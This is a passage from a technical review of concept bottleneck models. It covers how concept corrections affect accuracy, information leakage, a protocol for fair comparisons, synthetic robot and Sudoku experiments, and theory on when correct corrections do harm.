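The comparison of minimal CBMs with a plain CBM controls well for accuracy before correction. On CUB, the plain CBM started at 77.6%, and the minimal CBM started at 78.3% with a weak penalty, 77.4% with a medium one and 73.5% with a strong one. When the oracle corrected several concepts, the plain CBM's error could rise. The minimal CBMs with weak and medium penalties improved the most, particularly before the oracle had corrected every concept. On the animal photographs of AwA2, all the designs performed almost equally well under correction. The discussion of these results omits the CEM, which the study includes in its other tests.

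The paper attributes the improvement to removing unwanted information from the concept values, but the values written during correction could also explain it. The plain CBM got percentiles, while the minimal CBM got the +3 or −3 it had trained towards. The researchers estimated how much the concept values revealed about bird attributes outside the chosen groups, beyond what the concepts themselves explain. The estimate was 3.8% for the plain CBM and 3.4% for the minimal CBM with a weak penalty, a difference well within the variation between runs, yet the two models responded very differently to correction. Correcting one trained minimal CBM with both kinds of value would help to separate the two explanations.

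Galliamov and colleagues hold more constant within each pair, because the regularised model keeps the original's image network, training time and settings. On CUB, the average accuracy over the correction steps was 54.4 for a joint CBM and 65.6 and 64.6 for its two regularised versions. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which reports an accuracy of about 73% for the regularised versions before any correction and describes their curves as rising steadily. A curve that starts at 73% and only rises cannot average 65.6%, so the two experiments probably differed in the model or the scale.

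The models in each pair also differ by more than the penalty, because the regularised model has an extra layer that predicts a mean and a spread for each concept and adds random noise. Species accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 72.9% as the penalty's strength varied from 0.1 to 0.9, which would be surprising if the penalty caused most of the gain. Training the extra layer with the penalty set to zero would show how much of the gain comes from the layer and its noise.

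The residual study gives the models the same image network and a linear f, and averages three training runs. On the 22-concept version of CUB, its model started at 68.2% and passed 90% once the oracle had corrected every concept. A linear classifier that received only the 22 true values reached 84.9%, so the model was combining the corrections with information from the photograph. The residual model was ahead of the CEM after a few corrections, though much of that lead may be due to its starting 3.4 points ahead. It was slightly behind once all the concepts had been corrected.

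Two differences in this study bias the comparison in opposite directions. The hard and stochastic CBMs were not trained on corrections, which favours the new model. However, the researchers used the percentile rule for both the stochastic CBM and their own model, although Vandenhirtz and colleagues had found it weaker. They also ran their design without L_int, which separates the effect of the training from that of the extra units. They did not isolate the effect of letting corrections shift those units, and they acknowledge that this effect may be small if the learned covariances are weak.

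### Deliberately wrong corrections as a control

A flat curve can mean that f ignores the concepts or that the concepts carry little information about the label. Setting the concepts to wrong values helps show whether f uses them. If correct values raise a model's accuracy from 70% to 95% and wrong ones lower it to 20%, its predictions clearly depend on the concepts. If correct values gave 74% and wrong ones 66%, its predictions would depend mostly on something else. If wrong values also raised accuracy, the gain could not come from what the concepts mean, and the researcher should look for a fault in the experiment.

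*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) used this control on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA to compare a plain CBM, a CEM and a CBM with a penalty that groups related filters in the image network. The CEM and the grouped CBM had nearly the same starting accuracy on CUB (68.8% and 68.7%) and the same on CelebA (53.2%), so starting accuracy cannot explain why they responded differently on those datasets. Setting concepts to their correct values helped the grouped CBM almost as much as the plain one, but helped the CEM less. Setting every concept to a wrong value hurt the grouped CBM more than the CEM.

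Huang and colleagues argue that greater capacity might explain why a model gains more from correct concept values, but not why it loses more from wrong ones. One would expect both effects if less information bypassed the concepts, but Huang and colleagues do not claim to have measured leakage. Each curve comes from a single training run, so small gaps between the models could be due to chance.

The choice of wrong values also matters. About 80% of the voted values on CUB are "absent", so reversing all 112 would describe a bird with about 90 features present, including several wing colours at once. No species looks like this, and f may fail just because the list is unusual. A better control would copy the list of another species. If f relies on the concepts, it should predict that species, which is a more specific result than a fall in accuracy.

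A large drop in accuracy under wrong corrections is evidence that a model uses its concepts, but it is not necessarily good for the user. A person who occasionally makes mistakes may be better off with a model that still relies partly on the image.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Fix the dataset, concept list and test images for all models. On CUB, run the oracle once with voted labels and once with labels recorded for each photograph. Include an incomplete list if any of the designs lets extra information through.
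2. Give every model the same pretrained image network, the same limit on training time and the same number of tuning trials. Choose settings on validation images and stop training by the same rule.
3. Train each design with and without simulated corrections, using the same frequency and order. For a plain CBM, include independent training.
4. Try several written values for each model on the validation images, such as probabilities of 0 and 1, percentiles or the design's own rule. Use the best one in the test and report the others.
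5. Add the same kind of update network to every model that does not already update related concepts. Show its curve with and without the network.
6. Correct the same concepts in the same random order for all models. In a separate plot, let each model choose by its own uncertainty. Count the answers a person would have to give.
7. Plot accuracy from zero corrections to the full list. Add the best black box built on the same image network and a classifier that receives only the true concepts.
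8. Repeat the test with the same number of wrong values. Also write the model's own answers back in, a control that shows whether the act of replacement changes the label by itself.
9. Train each version at least five times and report the difference between models for each number of corrections, with its variation between runs.

Most research groups have enough computing power for this comparison. Four designs, each trained with and without corrections and repeated five times, require 40 training runs. Vandenhirtz and colleagues estimate that their runs took eight hours on average on a single graphics card. At that rate, the 40 runs would take 320 hours, compared with about 1,200 for their main experiments. The update networks add little training time because they can be trained on finished models, and the remaining steps only require testing.

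### Where researchers can reasonably disagree

The main disagreement is over whether a fair comparison should include training on corrections. Vandenhirtz and colleagues wanted to compare ways of representing concepts, so it made sense to remove any extra training from the CEM. But the CEM's designers proposed training it with random corrections. Nobody choosing a model for actual use would have a reason to leave them out, because a user who plans to correct concepts benefits from a model trained on corrections.

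The advantage from training with interventions is unfair only if the paper credits it to the architecture. If a new model beats a CEM only when the CEM was trained without interventions, the result shows that this training matters. The case for the architecture is much stronger if the new model wins both with and without such training. The training can also make a model depend on the conditions it used, including perfect answers and voted labels, so the model's lead may shrink when a person makes the corrections.

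Researchers can also disagree about whether to reuse the baselines' published settings or retune every model. Reusing the settings respects the original work and avoids accusations of careless tuning, but a short training schedule can be misleading, as the difference between 70.8% and 79.5% for the same CBM shows. Retuning compares the designs more fairly, though researchers usually know their own design best and may tune it more skilfully.

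Which black box to compare a CBM with depends on the claim. A black box with the same narrow layer as the CBM helps isolate how much accuracy is lost by predicting named concepts. A developer deciding whether to use a CBM at all needs to compare it with the most accurate black box available, because they would be free to drop the narrow layer.

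## Controlled experiments on synthetic data with a known labelling rule

With synthetic data, researchers write the labelling rule themselves, so they can change one condition at a time and calculate how accurate a perfect f could be. In CUB, nobody knows the exact rule that connects the concepts to the species, so it is hard to tell why an intervention curve is flat.

### Noise, hidden concepts and diversity

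Shin and colleagues generated data of this kind in 2023. Their standard set had 100 concepts and 100 classes, with the classes arranged in pairs that differed in only two concepts. A program turned each list of concept values into an input by mixing the values and adding random noise. They tested three conditions, each with its own causal graph (a diagram of which quantities affect which).

Noise in the input makes concepts harder to predict. When the program corrected the least certain concepts first, halving the task error took two corrections at a noise variance of 0.5 and 17 at a variance of 2.0.

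Concepts were hidden by removing them from the model's list. Correcting every concept on the list reduced the error to zero when none were hidden, but left an error of about 13% when half were hidden. The way the data was built explains this figure. About a quarter of the time, hiding half the concepts removes both of the concepts that separate a given pair of classes. The class predictor f can then do no better than chance between those two classes, which gives an expected error of about 12%.

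Flipping each concept value with a fixed probability, so that two examples of the same class could differ, raised the error both before and after correction.

The number of similar classes also affected which selection policy worked best. Ranking concepts by the expected fall in label uncertainty did worse than random order when no classes were similar, but beat every other policy a user could follow when classes came in similar groups of ten.

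### A robot task with a written rule

Skirzyński and colleagues used small drawings of fictional robots, which are either Glorps or Drents. Their main rule gives each robot a score:

score = 6·(closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8·(pointy feet) − 3·(knees) − 2·(elbows) − 16.5

Each feature counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if not. The program multiplies the score by 4.2 and applies a logistic function to get the probability that the robot is a Glorp. A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, pointy feet and none of the other features scores 3.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. The same robot with flat feet instead would score −4.5 and almost certainly be a Drent.

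The models never receive elbows as a concept. One list, the true concepts, contains the other seven features. The second is the list a researcher might write after studying a sample of robots without realising that it only matters whether the feet are pointy or flat. It replaces foot shape with the six specific shapes in the training sample, which makes 12 "discovered" concepts. The test robots have ten foot shapes in equal numbers, so 40% have feet that are not on the list. For those robots, the correct value of all six foot concepts is "absent".

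The black-box baseline scored 88%. The last column of the table follows from the rule by calculation and does not appear in the paper.

| Concept list | CBM before correction | CBM after correction | Best possible from the corrected concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 84.5% | 92.0% | about 93% |
| Discovered | 77.6% | 85.7% | about 87% |

The calculation assumes that each feature is present in half of the robots, which reproduces the paper's figure of 8% of robots close to the border between the types. When f uses the true concepts, it lacks only information about the elbows, but with the discovered concepts it also has to guess the foot shape of 40% of the robots.

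The CBM therefore came within about a point of the limit on both concept lists. The discovered concepts caused the shortfall, since even a perfect f that received every correct value would have scored slightly below the black box.

### Why the other designs fell short

The CBM passes only present-or-absent values to f, so f gets no information about foot shape when the foot is unfamiliar. The other three designs can pass more information to f, but they were also less accurate after correction with the discovered concepts than with the true ones.

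A CEM computes its concept vectors from the image, so they can still encode the foot shape when all six foot concepts are absent. To check this, Skirzyński and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell pointy from flat feet using only the CEM's foot vectors. When they trained and tested it on robots with unfamiliar feet, it was at least 99% accurate. When they trained it on familiar feet and tested it on unfamiliar ones, its accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% over four runs. The vectors encoded the foot shape, but in a form that f had not learned to use. Before any correction, the CEM was about 90% accurate on robots with familiar feet and 71–83% accurate on the rest.

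The probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. A correction replaces this distribution with a fixed vector for "present" or "absent". Training fits these two vectors to the concept detector, not to the label. At 32 by 32 pixels, the detector can do no better than chance on knees, so the two knee vectors are almost identical. A correction therefore barely changes what f receives.

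The ProbCBM also had the highest leakage of the four designs, by a measure from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). A fixed vector removes the leaked information. With the discovered concepts, supplying correct values lowered the ProbCBM's accuracy by 6.7 percentage points on the robots that received them.

The energy-based CBM (ECBM) predicts the label directly from the image until someone corrects a concept, and from the concepts after that. After the first correction, it therefore relies on concepts that are still mostly uncorrected. Learning the discovered concepts also made the image-based prediction worse. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained the ECBM without them, its starting accuracy rose by 5 to 14 points in each of four runs.

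*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats poor performance after concepts are corrected as a sure sign of leakage. The ECBM looks like an exception, because its leakage score was close to zero and its poor performance came from switching between two ways of predicting.

A second rule uses only three features. A robot is a Drent if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees, and a Glorp otherwise. Glorps make up 87.5% of robots, so a model that always answers "Glorp" reaches that accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues chose this rule to resemble medical tasks in which the important class is rare. The table gives accuracy with the true concepts and perfect corrections, averaged over four runs.

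| Concepts corrected | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 83.9% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| CEM | 86.4% | 93.2% | 93.3% | 95.9% |
| ProbCBM | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| ECBM | 86.9% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 93.7% |

The CBM, whose f was trained independently on true concept values, had the lowest accuracy before correction and the highest after one correction. The CEM benefited from random corrections during training, which let the label loss shape the vectors that corrections insert. The ProbCBM had the highest accuracy before correction because it labelled every robot a Glorp, and the first corrections rarely changed that label.

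### Replacing a concept with the model's own answer

An intervention supplies a value and overwrites the model's own prediction. To separate the two effects, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated their interventions with the model's own answers. If the model gave "round head" a probability of 0.7, the program replaced 0.7 with "present". This added no new information, so any change in accuracy came from the overwriting.

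This control covered the two hand-labelled lists and three automatically labelled ones. Of those three, one had the same 12 discovered concepts, one was written by an LLM, and one came from a fixed vocabulary. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy on the robots that received corrections.

| Concept list | CBM, own answers | CBM, correct answers | CEM, own answers | CEM, correct answers |
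|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.0 | +25.4 | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Discovered | 0.0 | +27.7 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Discovered, automatic labels | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Written by an LLM | −7.8 | −7.8 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| Fixed vocabulary | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.1 |

With hand labels, the CBM already passes 0 or 1 to f, so writing its own predictions back changes nothing and the whole gain comes from the correct values. The CEM loses accuracy when its own predictions are written back, because the program rounds uncertain ones to "present" or "absent". A probability of 0.55 for knees becomes "present", which is wrong about half the time. Correct values more than make up for this loss.

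With automatic labels, replacing the concept scores with the model's own answers lowered accuracy about as much as replacing them with the correct ones. Overwriting the scores therefore caused nearly all of the loss, and whether the answers were correct made almost no difference. The likely reason is leakage. In this version of the CBM, f receives a continuous score for each concept, and the score for "round head" may also vary with the shape of the feet. Correcting the score by the percentile rule erases that variation.

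The percentiles could also contribute to the low accuracy, since f learned from a continuous range of scores and may handle extreme values badly. Retraining f on scores reduced to two values would test this. If accuracy stayed low, the overwriting must have removed information that f needed.

The control is easy to run because it requires no new labels or training. Without it, a researcher could easily blame the fall in accuracy on incorrect concept labels.

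### A constraint that blocks corrections

Developers sometimes restrict the weights in f to match what experts believe, for instance by requiring a symptom to count towards a diagnosis. Skirzyński and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong belief by setting the weight on knees to zero. This might seem reasonable, because both types of robot often have knees and the knee detector is right only about half the time.

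With the three-feature rule, training accuracy rose only from 88% to 88.1%. But when measured after three corrections, the CBM with the true concepts went from 10.2 points above the black box to 0.3 below it. With finer foot concepts, it went from 6.9 points above to 8 below. In the experiments with the longer rule, a constraint on knees raised accuracy before correction but still removed most of the gain.

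The constraint stops f from using a value that is little better than a random guess before correction, but it also stops f from using the correct value afterwards. A developer who checked only the accuracy before correction would probably keep the constraint. Feature selection could cause the same problem if it drops concepts that a detector predicts badly, because those are often the concepts a person could help with most.

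### An LLM as the corrector

Skirzyński and colleagues also replaced the oracle with two fallible correctors: a simulated expert that gave the right answer 80% of the time, and an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was given higher-resolution images of each robot than the CBM. The two were equally accurate on average across all the concepts, but the expert achieved 42% of the gain possible with perfect answers, while the LLM achieved only 11%.

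The difference comes from knees, which the LLM was right about for 50% of robots and the expert for 80%. Accurate answers about knees are especially useful because, under the longer rule, knees determine which type is more likely for about one robot in six, and the CBM's own detector can't recognise them.

The researchers confirmed this by swapping only the two correctors' answers about knees. The figures are for the true concepts, with at most one correction per robot.

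| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 84.5% |
| Expert | 88.6% |
| LLM | 83.9% |
| LLM, with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5% |
| Expert, with the LLM's answers on knees | 84.0% |

Swapping the answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. A better test is how often it is right about the concepts that the model gets wrong and that affect the label.

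Accuracy fell from 88.6% with one correction from the expert to 86.0% with all of them, probably because the expert was wrong 20% of the time and so overwrote some correct predictions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might recognise the knees. The experiment shows how a corrector that seems capable can fail, but it doesn't establish whether LLMs in general can replace a human corrector.

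### Sudoku boards and the cost of checking

The robot task represents an expert who wants help with a decision. To represent offices that want to automate routine cases, Skirzyński and colleagues used pictures of completed Sudoku boards with handwritten digits. The model decides whether a board is valid using 27 concepts, each recording whether one row, column or 3×3 block is correct. A board is valid only if all 27 are true. If the model is too uncertain to meet a 99% accuracy target, it defers the board to a person, who can check individual concepts.

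This structure magnifies small errors. If each concept has an error rate ε and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on a board is

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷

At 50 pixels per cell, the CBM got 2.5% of concepts wrong and made at least one mistake on 25% of boards. Independent mistakes would have affected about half of the boards, but one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block together, so the mistakes cluster on fewer boards. At 10 pixels per cell, the concept error rate rose to 7.7%, the share of boards with a mistake rose to 59%, and every design automated less work.

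The next table gives WorkSaved at 50 pixels. WorkSaved is the share of boards the model decides minus the share of concepts a person checks. The black-box model decided almost no boards at this accuracy target.

| Checks per deferred board | None | Up to 3 | All | Deferred boards still undecided after all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 42% |
| CEM | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 12% |
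| ProbCBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 49% |
| ECBM | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 38% |

For the CBM, going from three checks to all 27 raised the share of decided boards by only 4.5 points, from 84.0% to 88.5%. The extra checks made up about 12% of all possible checks, so WorkSaved fell by 7.4 points.

The extra checks achieved so little because of f. An invalid board breaks at least two of the 27 conditions, but the CBM's f gave boards with exactly two broken conditions an 89% probability of being valid. It adds up evidence from all 27 concepts, so the 25 satisfied conditions outweighed the two broken ones. The CEM's f gave such boards a lower probability of being valid, which is why it classified most of them correctly once a person had checked every concept.

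A person who has checked all 27 conditions already knows whether the board is valid. The model defers these boards only because its f has not fully learned the rule. An office that knows its rule could write it into f directly. Skirzyński and colleagues tried this with 30% of the training labels deliberately made wrong. A CBM with a learned f lost about 5 points of accuracy and the black box lost about 20, while a CBM with the rule written in lost no accuracy.

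The best number of checks can be chosen without knowing the rule. For the CBM, WorkSaved peaked at three checks per deferred board at 50 pixels and eight at 10 pixels, and choosing the number on validation boards lowered WorkSaved by only about half a point. At accuracy targets of 90% and 95%, checking every concept saved at least as much work as checking three. The drawback of extra checks therefore depends on the target being strict, as well as on f.

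### What carries over to real data

Skirzyński and colleagues warn that their tasks are simpler than real ones, so the accuracies and savings may be too high. They expect a finding to transfer to real tasks that share the mechanism behind it. For example, the Sudoku results should apply to checking documents, where one missing signature can invalidate a whole form.

The mechanisms are more trustworthy than the ranking of the designs, which changed between versions of the Sudoku experiment. In an earlier version, with 18 pixels per cell and a 95% accuracy target, the ProbCBM decided 78% of boards without help and the other designs decided 44–51%. In the later version, with 10 pixels per cell and the same target, the ECBM decided the most boards (84%) and the ProbCBM decided 64%. The later figures are averages over ten runs, and the results varied widely between runs.

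*Concept Benchmark*, a free Python package on PyPI, includes both tasks and lets other researchers change the rule, the concept list, the share of missing labels and the corrector. The rule in the settings is worth checking before use, because the documentation for version 0.1.5 describes knees as a sign of a Glorp, but under the default weights they count against that label.

The effect of missing concepts probably carries over to real data, since Verghese and colleagues found that corrections on CUB did more harm when the concept list was less complete. Skirzyński and colleagues tested their result about automatic labels on two real datasets, Derm7pt and CUB. Derm7pt contains magnified images of skin lesions that clinicians labelled with seven concepts. They used the first 25 species in CUB and all 312 attributes, with the workers' original labels for each photograph. For the automatic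 labels, they used CLIP to score how well each concept matched an image.

| Concepts corrected | None | Up to 1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, clinicians' labels | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt, automatic labels | 69.7% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| CUB, workers' labels | 39.6% | 43.6% | 70.6% |
| CUB, automatic labels | 84.8% | 83.6% | 44.5% |

As with the robots, corrections on both datasets helped with human labels but not with automatic ones. The Derm7pt result is the stronger evidence because it averages several training runs and the corrected model scored well above both uncorrected models.

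The CUB figures come from a single run, but they show that per-image labels can support a large gain when there are only 25 species to separate and 312 attributes to correct. Ten corrections raised accuracy by only about 3 points, so most of the gain required far more corrections than a person would want to make. Even after all 312, the model with human labels was 14 points less accurate than the uncorrected automatic model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would choose the automatic model and not correct its concepts.

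## Theory and path-by-path tests of when a correct correction does harm

With automatic labels, the robot and bird models lost accuracy even when the oracle supplied correct values for all their concepts. This can happen because, unless training is independent, the label predictor f learns from the encoder's predictions, including their errors and any leaked information, rather than from true concept values alone. A correction changes one of these inputs and leaves the others unchanged, which can give f a combination that did not occur in training.

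*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so the true values of these two concepts cannot distinguish them. A jointly trained CBM can still do so if its encoder makes the probability of "fur" slightly higher than that of "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dog gets 0.90 for fur and 0.92 for tail, and f predicts "dog" because the tail value is higher. A user confirms that the animal has fur, which sets the fur value to 1. Fur is now higher than tail, so f predicts "cat". If the user also confirms the tail, both values are 1 and f can no longer use the difference between them to choose a class.

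### Evidence that leakage spoils corrections

Havasi and colleagues tested corrections on two datasets whose concepts fully determine the label: CUB with voted labels, and hospital records from which the model predicts an early-warning score between 0 and 15 using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". On both, the sequential and joint models with soft concepts became less accurate as the oracle corrected more concept groups, while independent and hard models improved. One joint model predicted the right species for 82.1% of bird photographs but got the whole concept list right for only 0.1%, so its f must have relied on something other than the concepts as named.

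Other results on the same bird labels conflict with this. Koh and colleagues' 2020 sequential model improved with corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga later found that every leaky design he tried improved when all 112 concepts were available, although a CEM trained without random corrections improved very little. Havasi and colleagues included joint models with a weight as low as 0.001 on the concept loss, which may explain some of their falling curves. The low weight cannot explain the falling curve of their sequential model, because sequential training has no such weight.

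Mahinpei and colleagues, whose digit experiment did much to start the worry about leakage, studied what the concept values contain and ran no interventions. In their task with one hidden concept, each of the two units for known concepts also predicted the hidden one, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75. When they added a spare unit for the hidden concept, it did not reliably learn that concept, and the leakage continued.

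*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces the problem to the concept loss, which trains each unit to predict its concept but does not penalise it for storing other information. Because the unit's value also depends on other features of the image, the right value to write for "striped chest" is undefined. The leakage can be large. On MPI3D, one of the paper's datasets of rendered objects, a plain CBM was 99.9% accurate, while two designs that pass f little beyond the concepts reached only 24%.

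If corrections erased the leaked information, the plain CBM should have lost most of that accuracy once the oracle had corrected everything, but corrections changed little. The paper attributes this to weak concepts, which explains why corrections did not help but not why they did so little damage.

### The argument for benign leakage

In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga replied that some leakage is necessary when the concept set is incomplete. On the 22-concept version of CUB, an independent CBM was 47.6% accurate before correction. A hybrid CBM, which has a side channel of extra units, reached 73.3%.

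He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a hybrid CBM with extra units Z, they are

sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here X is the image, Y the label, C the true concepts and Ĉ the predicted ones, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. Sufficiency requires the extra units to contain all the information about the label that the image provides beyond the true concepts. Localisation requires each predicted concept to provide as much information about the label beyond the rest of the model's representation as the corresponding true concept provides beyond the other true concepts.

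*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* treats leakage as a fault and measures it with I(Y; Ĉ | C), which is almost the same quantity as sufficiency. It estimates this by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing their losses. On synthetic data, reducing leakage usually lowered the estimate. But the estimate varied with the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. Estimates of sufficiency in real models would probably have the same problems.

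Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes a training loss instead of a direct check. The fully corrected loss is the ordinary task loss after the true value has replaced every predicted concept:

L_int = E[ℓ(f(c, z), y)]

The residual stochastic CBM uses a similar loss, but its extra units adjust to the corrections, whereas here z stays fixed. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising L_int is equivalent to maximising I(Y; Z | C), provided that corrections leave the extra units alone and f is flexible enough to represent the true relation. He does not prove that localisation follows, but he expects it to, because networks tend to learn simple solutions and using the value that a correction writes is simpler than storing the concept again elsewhere.

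On the 22-concept version of CUB, corrections did not help a joint CBM that passes logits to f, a CEM without random corrections, or a hybrid CBM with 500 extra units. After training with L_int, corrections helped all three, and the hybrid CBM's area under the ROC curve for concept prediction was 0.937, close to the independent CBM's 0.939.

He also compared how the two models use their concepts, by listing the five inputs that f weights most for each species. On average, the hybrid and independent CBMs shared 4.3 of the five. Two independent CBMs with different random starts shared 4.5, while a hybrid CBM without L_int shared only 2.0 with the independent one.

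In a more surprising test, he used no concept loss. He picked 22 units in an ordinary network and trained it with L_int, writing the true concept values into those units. Corrections then raised the network's accuracy, and the units learned to predict their concepts with an average area of 0.81.

These results show that leakage doesn't always make a model impossible to correct. The bird labels were voted, so every value L_int writes depends only on the species, which probably made L_int more effective. But leaky models also gained from corrections on CIFAR-10, where the concept labels came from an automatic pipeline, so voting is unlikely to explain all of the gains.

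Where a model stores its leaked information also affects whether correction does harm. With only 9 of the 85 concepts in the animal dataset AwA2, joint CBMs trained with L_int started out more accurate than independent ones but lost accuracy under correction. They had no extra units, so the leaked information was in the concept values that the oracle overwrote.

Espinosa Zarlenga does not claim that his two conditions guarantee useful corrections. He writes that no property of the representations alone can guarantee this, because the result also depends on f.

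### A numerical example from the proof

Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proved in October 2026 that corrections can do harm when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds approximately. The proof of their Theorem 1 uses a small constructed case, which is easier to follow as a story about car repairs.

Suppose a scratch adds 1 to a car's repair cost and a dent adds 3, so the cost is 0, 1, 3 or 4. Half of the cars have a scratch and, independently, half have a dent. "Scratched" is a named concept, and the encoder gets it wrong for 10% of cars. No concept covers dents, so information about them has to pass through the model's side channel, which is a single unit.

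The unit is 1 if the predicted scratch value and the true dent value differ, and 0 if they are the same. To recover the dent, f reverses this rule and counts a dent if the scratch value and the side channel differ. It then adds up the cost. The table shows this for a car that has both kinds of damage but whose scratch the encoder has missed.

| | Truth | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
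| Scratch value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Side channel | | 1 | 1 |
| Dent, as f works it out | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Before the correction, f accounted for the dent correctly and was off by 1 because of the scratch. The correction fixes the scratch, but the side channel still holds a value that worked only with the wrong scratch value, so f now misses the dent and is off by 3.

The same happens to every car whose scratch the encoder got wrong, and the other cars are unaffected. The average squared error therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.9. In general, if the encoder errs with probability p and a dent costs b, the error rises from p to b²p.

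The share of exactly right costs stays at 90%, so in this example the correction does harm by making the mistakes larger. Accuracy would fall if the garage only sorted repairs into cheap (0 or 1) and expensive (3 or 4). f would sort every car correctly before correction, because it always had the dent right, but would sort 10% of them incorrectly afterward.

The localisation condition compares amounts of information, not their content, so the example meets it exactly. The true scratch value gives one bit about the cost. The predicted scratch value, used with the side channel, also gives one bit, but f needs that bit to work out the dent.

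Sufficiency holds less well. The side channel should supply one bit about the dent beyond what the true scratch value reveals, but it supplies 0.47 bits less. With encoder errors on 1% of cars, the shortfall would be 0.08 bits. Verghese and colleagues can make the shortfall arbitrarily small by making errors rarer, and still make the harm arbitrarily large by raising the cost of a dent.

In this construction, the harm can grow without limit only in absolute terms, because a higher dent cost also increases the variance of the costs the model has to predict. That variance is (b² + 1)/4 and the harm is (b² − 1)p, so the harm is always less than 4p times the variance. With errors on 1% of cars, it stays below 4% of the variance however much a dent costs. The theorem shows that the two conditions do not rule out harm, but here the harm becomes small relative to the spread of the labels as sufficiency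 gets closer to exact.

A better side channel would record the dent, so that correcting the scratch would remove all the error. L_int would favour this side channel because its fully corrected loss is 0, compared with 0.9 for the one in the table. The theorem therefore counts against the two conditions but leaves open how well training with L_int works in practice, especially when a user stops before correcting every concept.

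### Harm at the endpoint and along the way

Intervention harm is R_S, the average task loss after an oracle corrects a set of concepts S, minus the average loss before any correction. Verghese and colleagues call it endpoint harm if S contains every concept and partial harm if it contains only some. L_int acts only on the case where every concept is corrected. A user with 50 concepts to check will rarely check them all, so partial harm matters more in practice.

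Monotonicity is a stricter requirement, under which no further correction may raise the loss:

R_{S ∪ {i}} ≤ R_S for every set S and every concept i outside it

Suppose the loss is 1.0 before any correction, 0.6 after one and 0.8 after two. The second correction violates monotonicity because it raises the loss, but neither stage counts as harmful because both losses are below the initial 1.0. If a model is monotonic, no set of corrections can be harmful on average.

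To train for this, the researchers add a monotonic loss. For each batch of training images they pick five random steps, each from a set S to the same set plus one more concept, and penalise the model whenever a step raises the loss on an image:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ_{S ∪ {i}} − ℓ_S)]

If a step raises the loss on one photograph from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers it on another from 0.9 to 0.5, the penalties are 0.2 and 0. The improvement on the second photograph does not offset the harm to the first, so L_mono is stricter than a requirement that the average loss never rise.

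The penalty can change f and the side channel, but the researchers block it from changing the predicted concepts. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by predicting concepts worse, making the uncorrected values less useful and the corrections look better. Without the block, concept errors rose significantly in their synthetic tests.

### The synthetic test

The synthetic data had five named concepts and between 2 and 15 hidden ones, all with continuous values. The researchers trained 10,500 hybrid CBMs, varying how much the hidden concepts counted towards a yes-or-no label, how the concepts were correlated, and the weights of L_int and L_mono. Five concepts give only 32 possible sets to correct and 120 orders for correcting all five, so the researchers could test every one.

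Without either loss, 84% of the correction orders passed through a harmful stage. L_int made the endpoint better than the start on average, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding L_mono reduced the worst partial harm by up to 99.7%, though L_mono alone was less effective than L_int at improving the endpoint. Moderate loss weights changed task accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

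When the hidden concepts mattered more, making the concept set less complete, endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders both rose, but the worst partial harm did not change noticeably.

### The bird test

For CUB, Verghese and colleagues chose 80 sets of 50 concepts. To measure how incomplete each set was, they trained a classifier to predict the species from the true values of the 50 concepts and compared its loss with that of a classifier that used only species frequencies. The first classifier's loss was 60% to 86% of the second's, depending on the set, so even the most complete set left much of the uncertainty about the species.

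They trained three hybrid CBMs on each set: one with neither loss, one with L_int, and one with both. They started all three from the same weights and tested all 240 models on the same 512 random orders of correction.

According to the appendix, training and correction both used CUB's image-level labels, which are the workers' answers for each photograph, so majority voting cannot explain the results. But a single worker's answer may be wrong, so some "correct" corrections probably gave f false information, which may account for part of the harm. The comparison between the three kinds of training is more reliable, because all three used the same labels. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiments used voted labels, which may be one reason corrections helped much more there.

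Training with L_int cut the average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting all 50 concepts now helped slightly. But 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one harmful stage. Adding L_mono reduced this share to 51.4%, and the worst partial harm, averaged over the 80 sets, fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

Species accuracy before correction was about 78% in all three cases, but adding the losses made concept predictions less accurate. Their mean squared error rose from 0.141 with neither loss to 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both.

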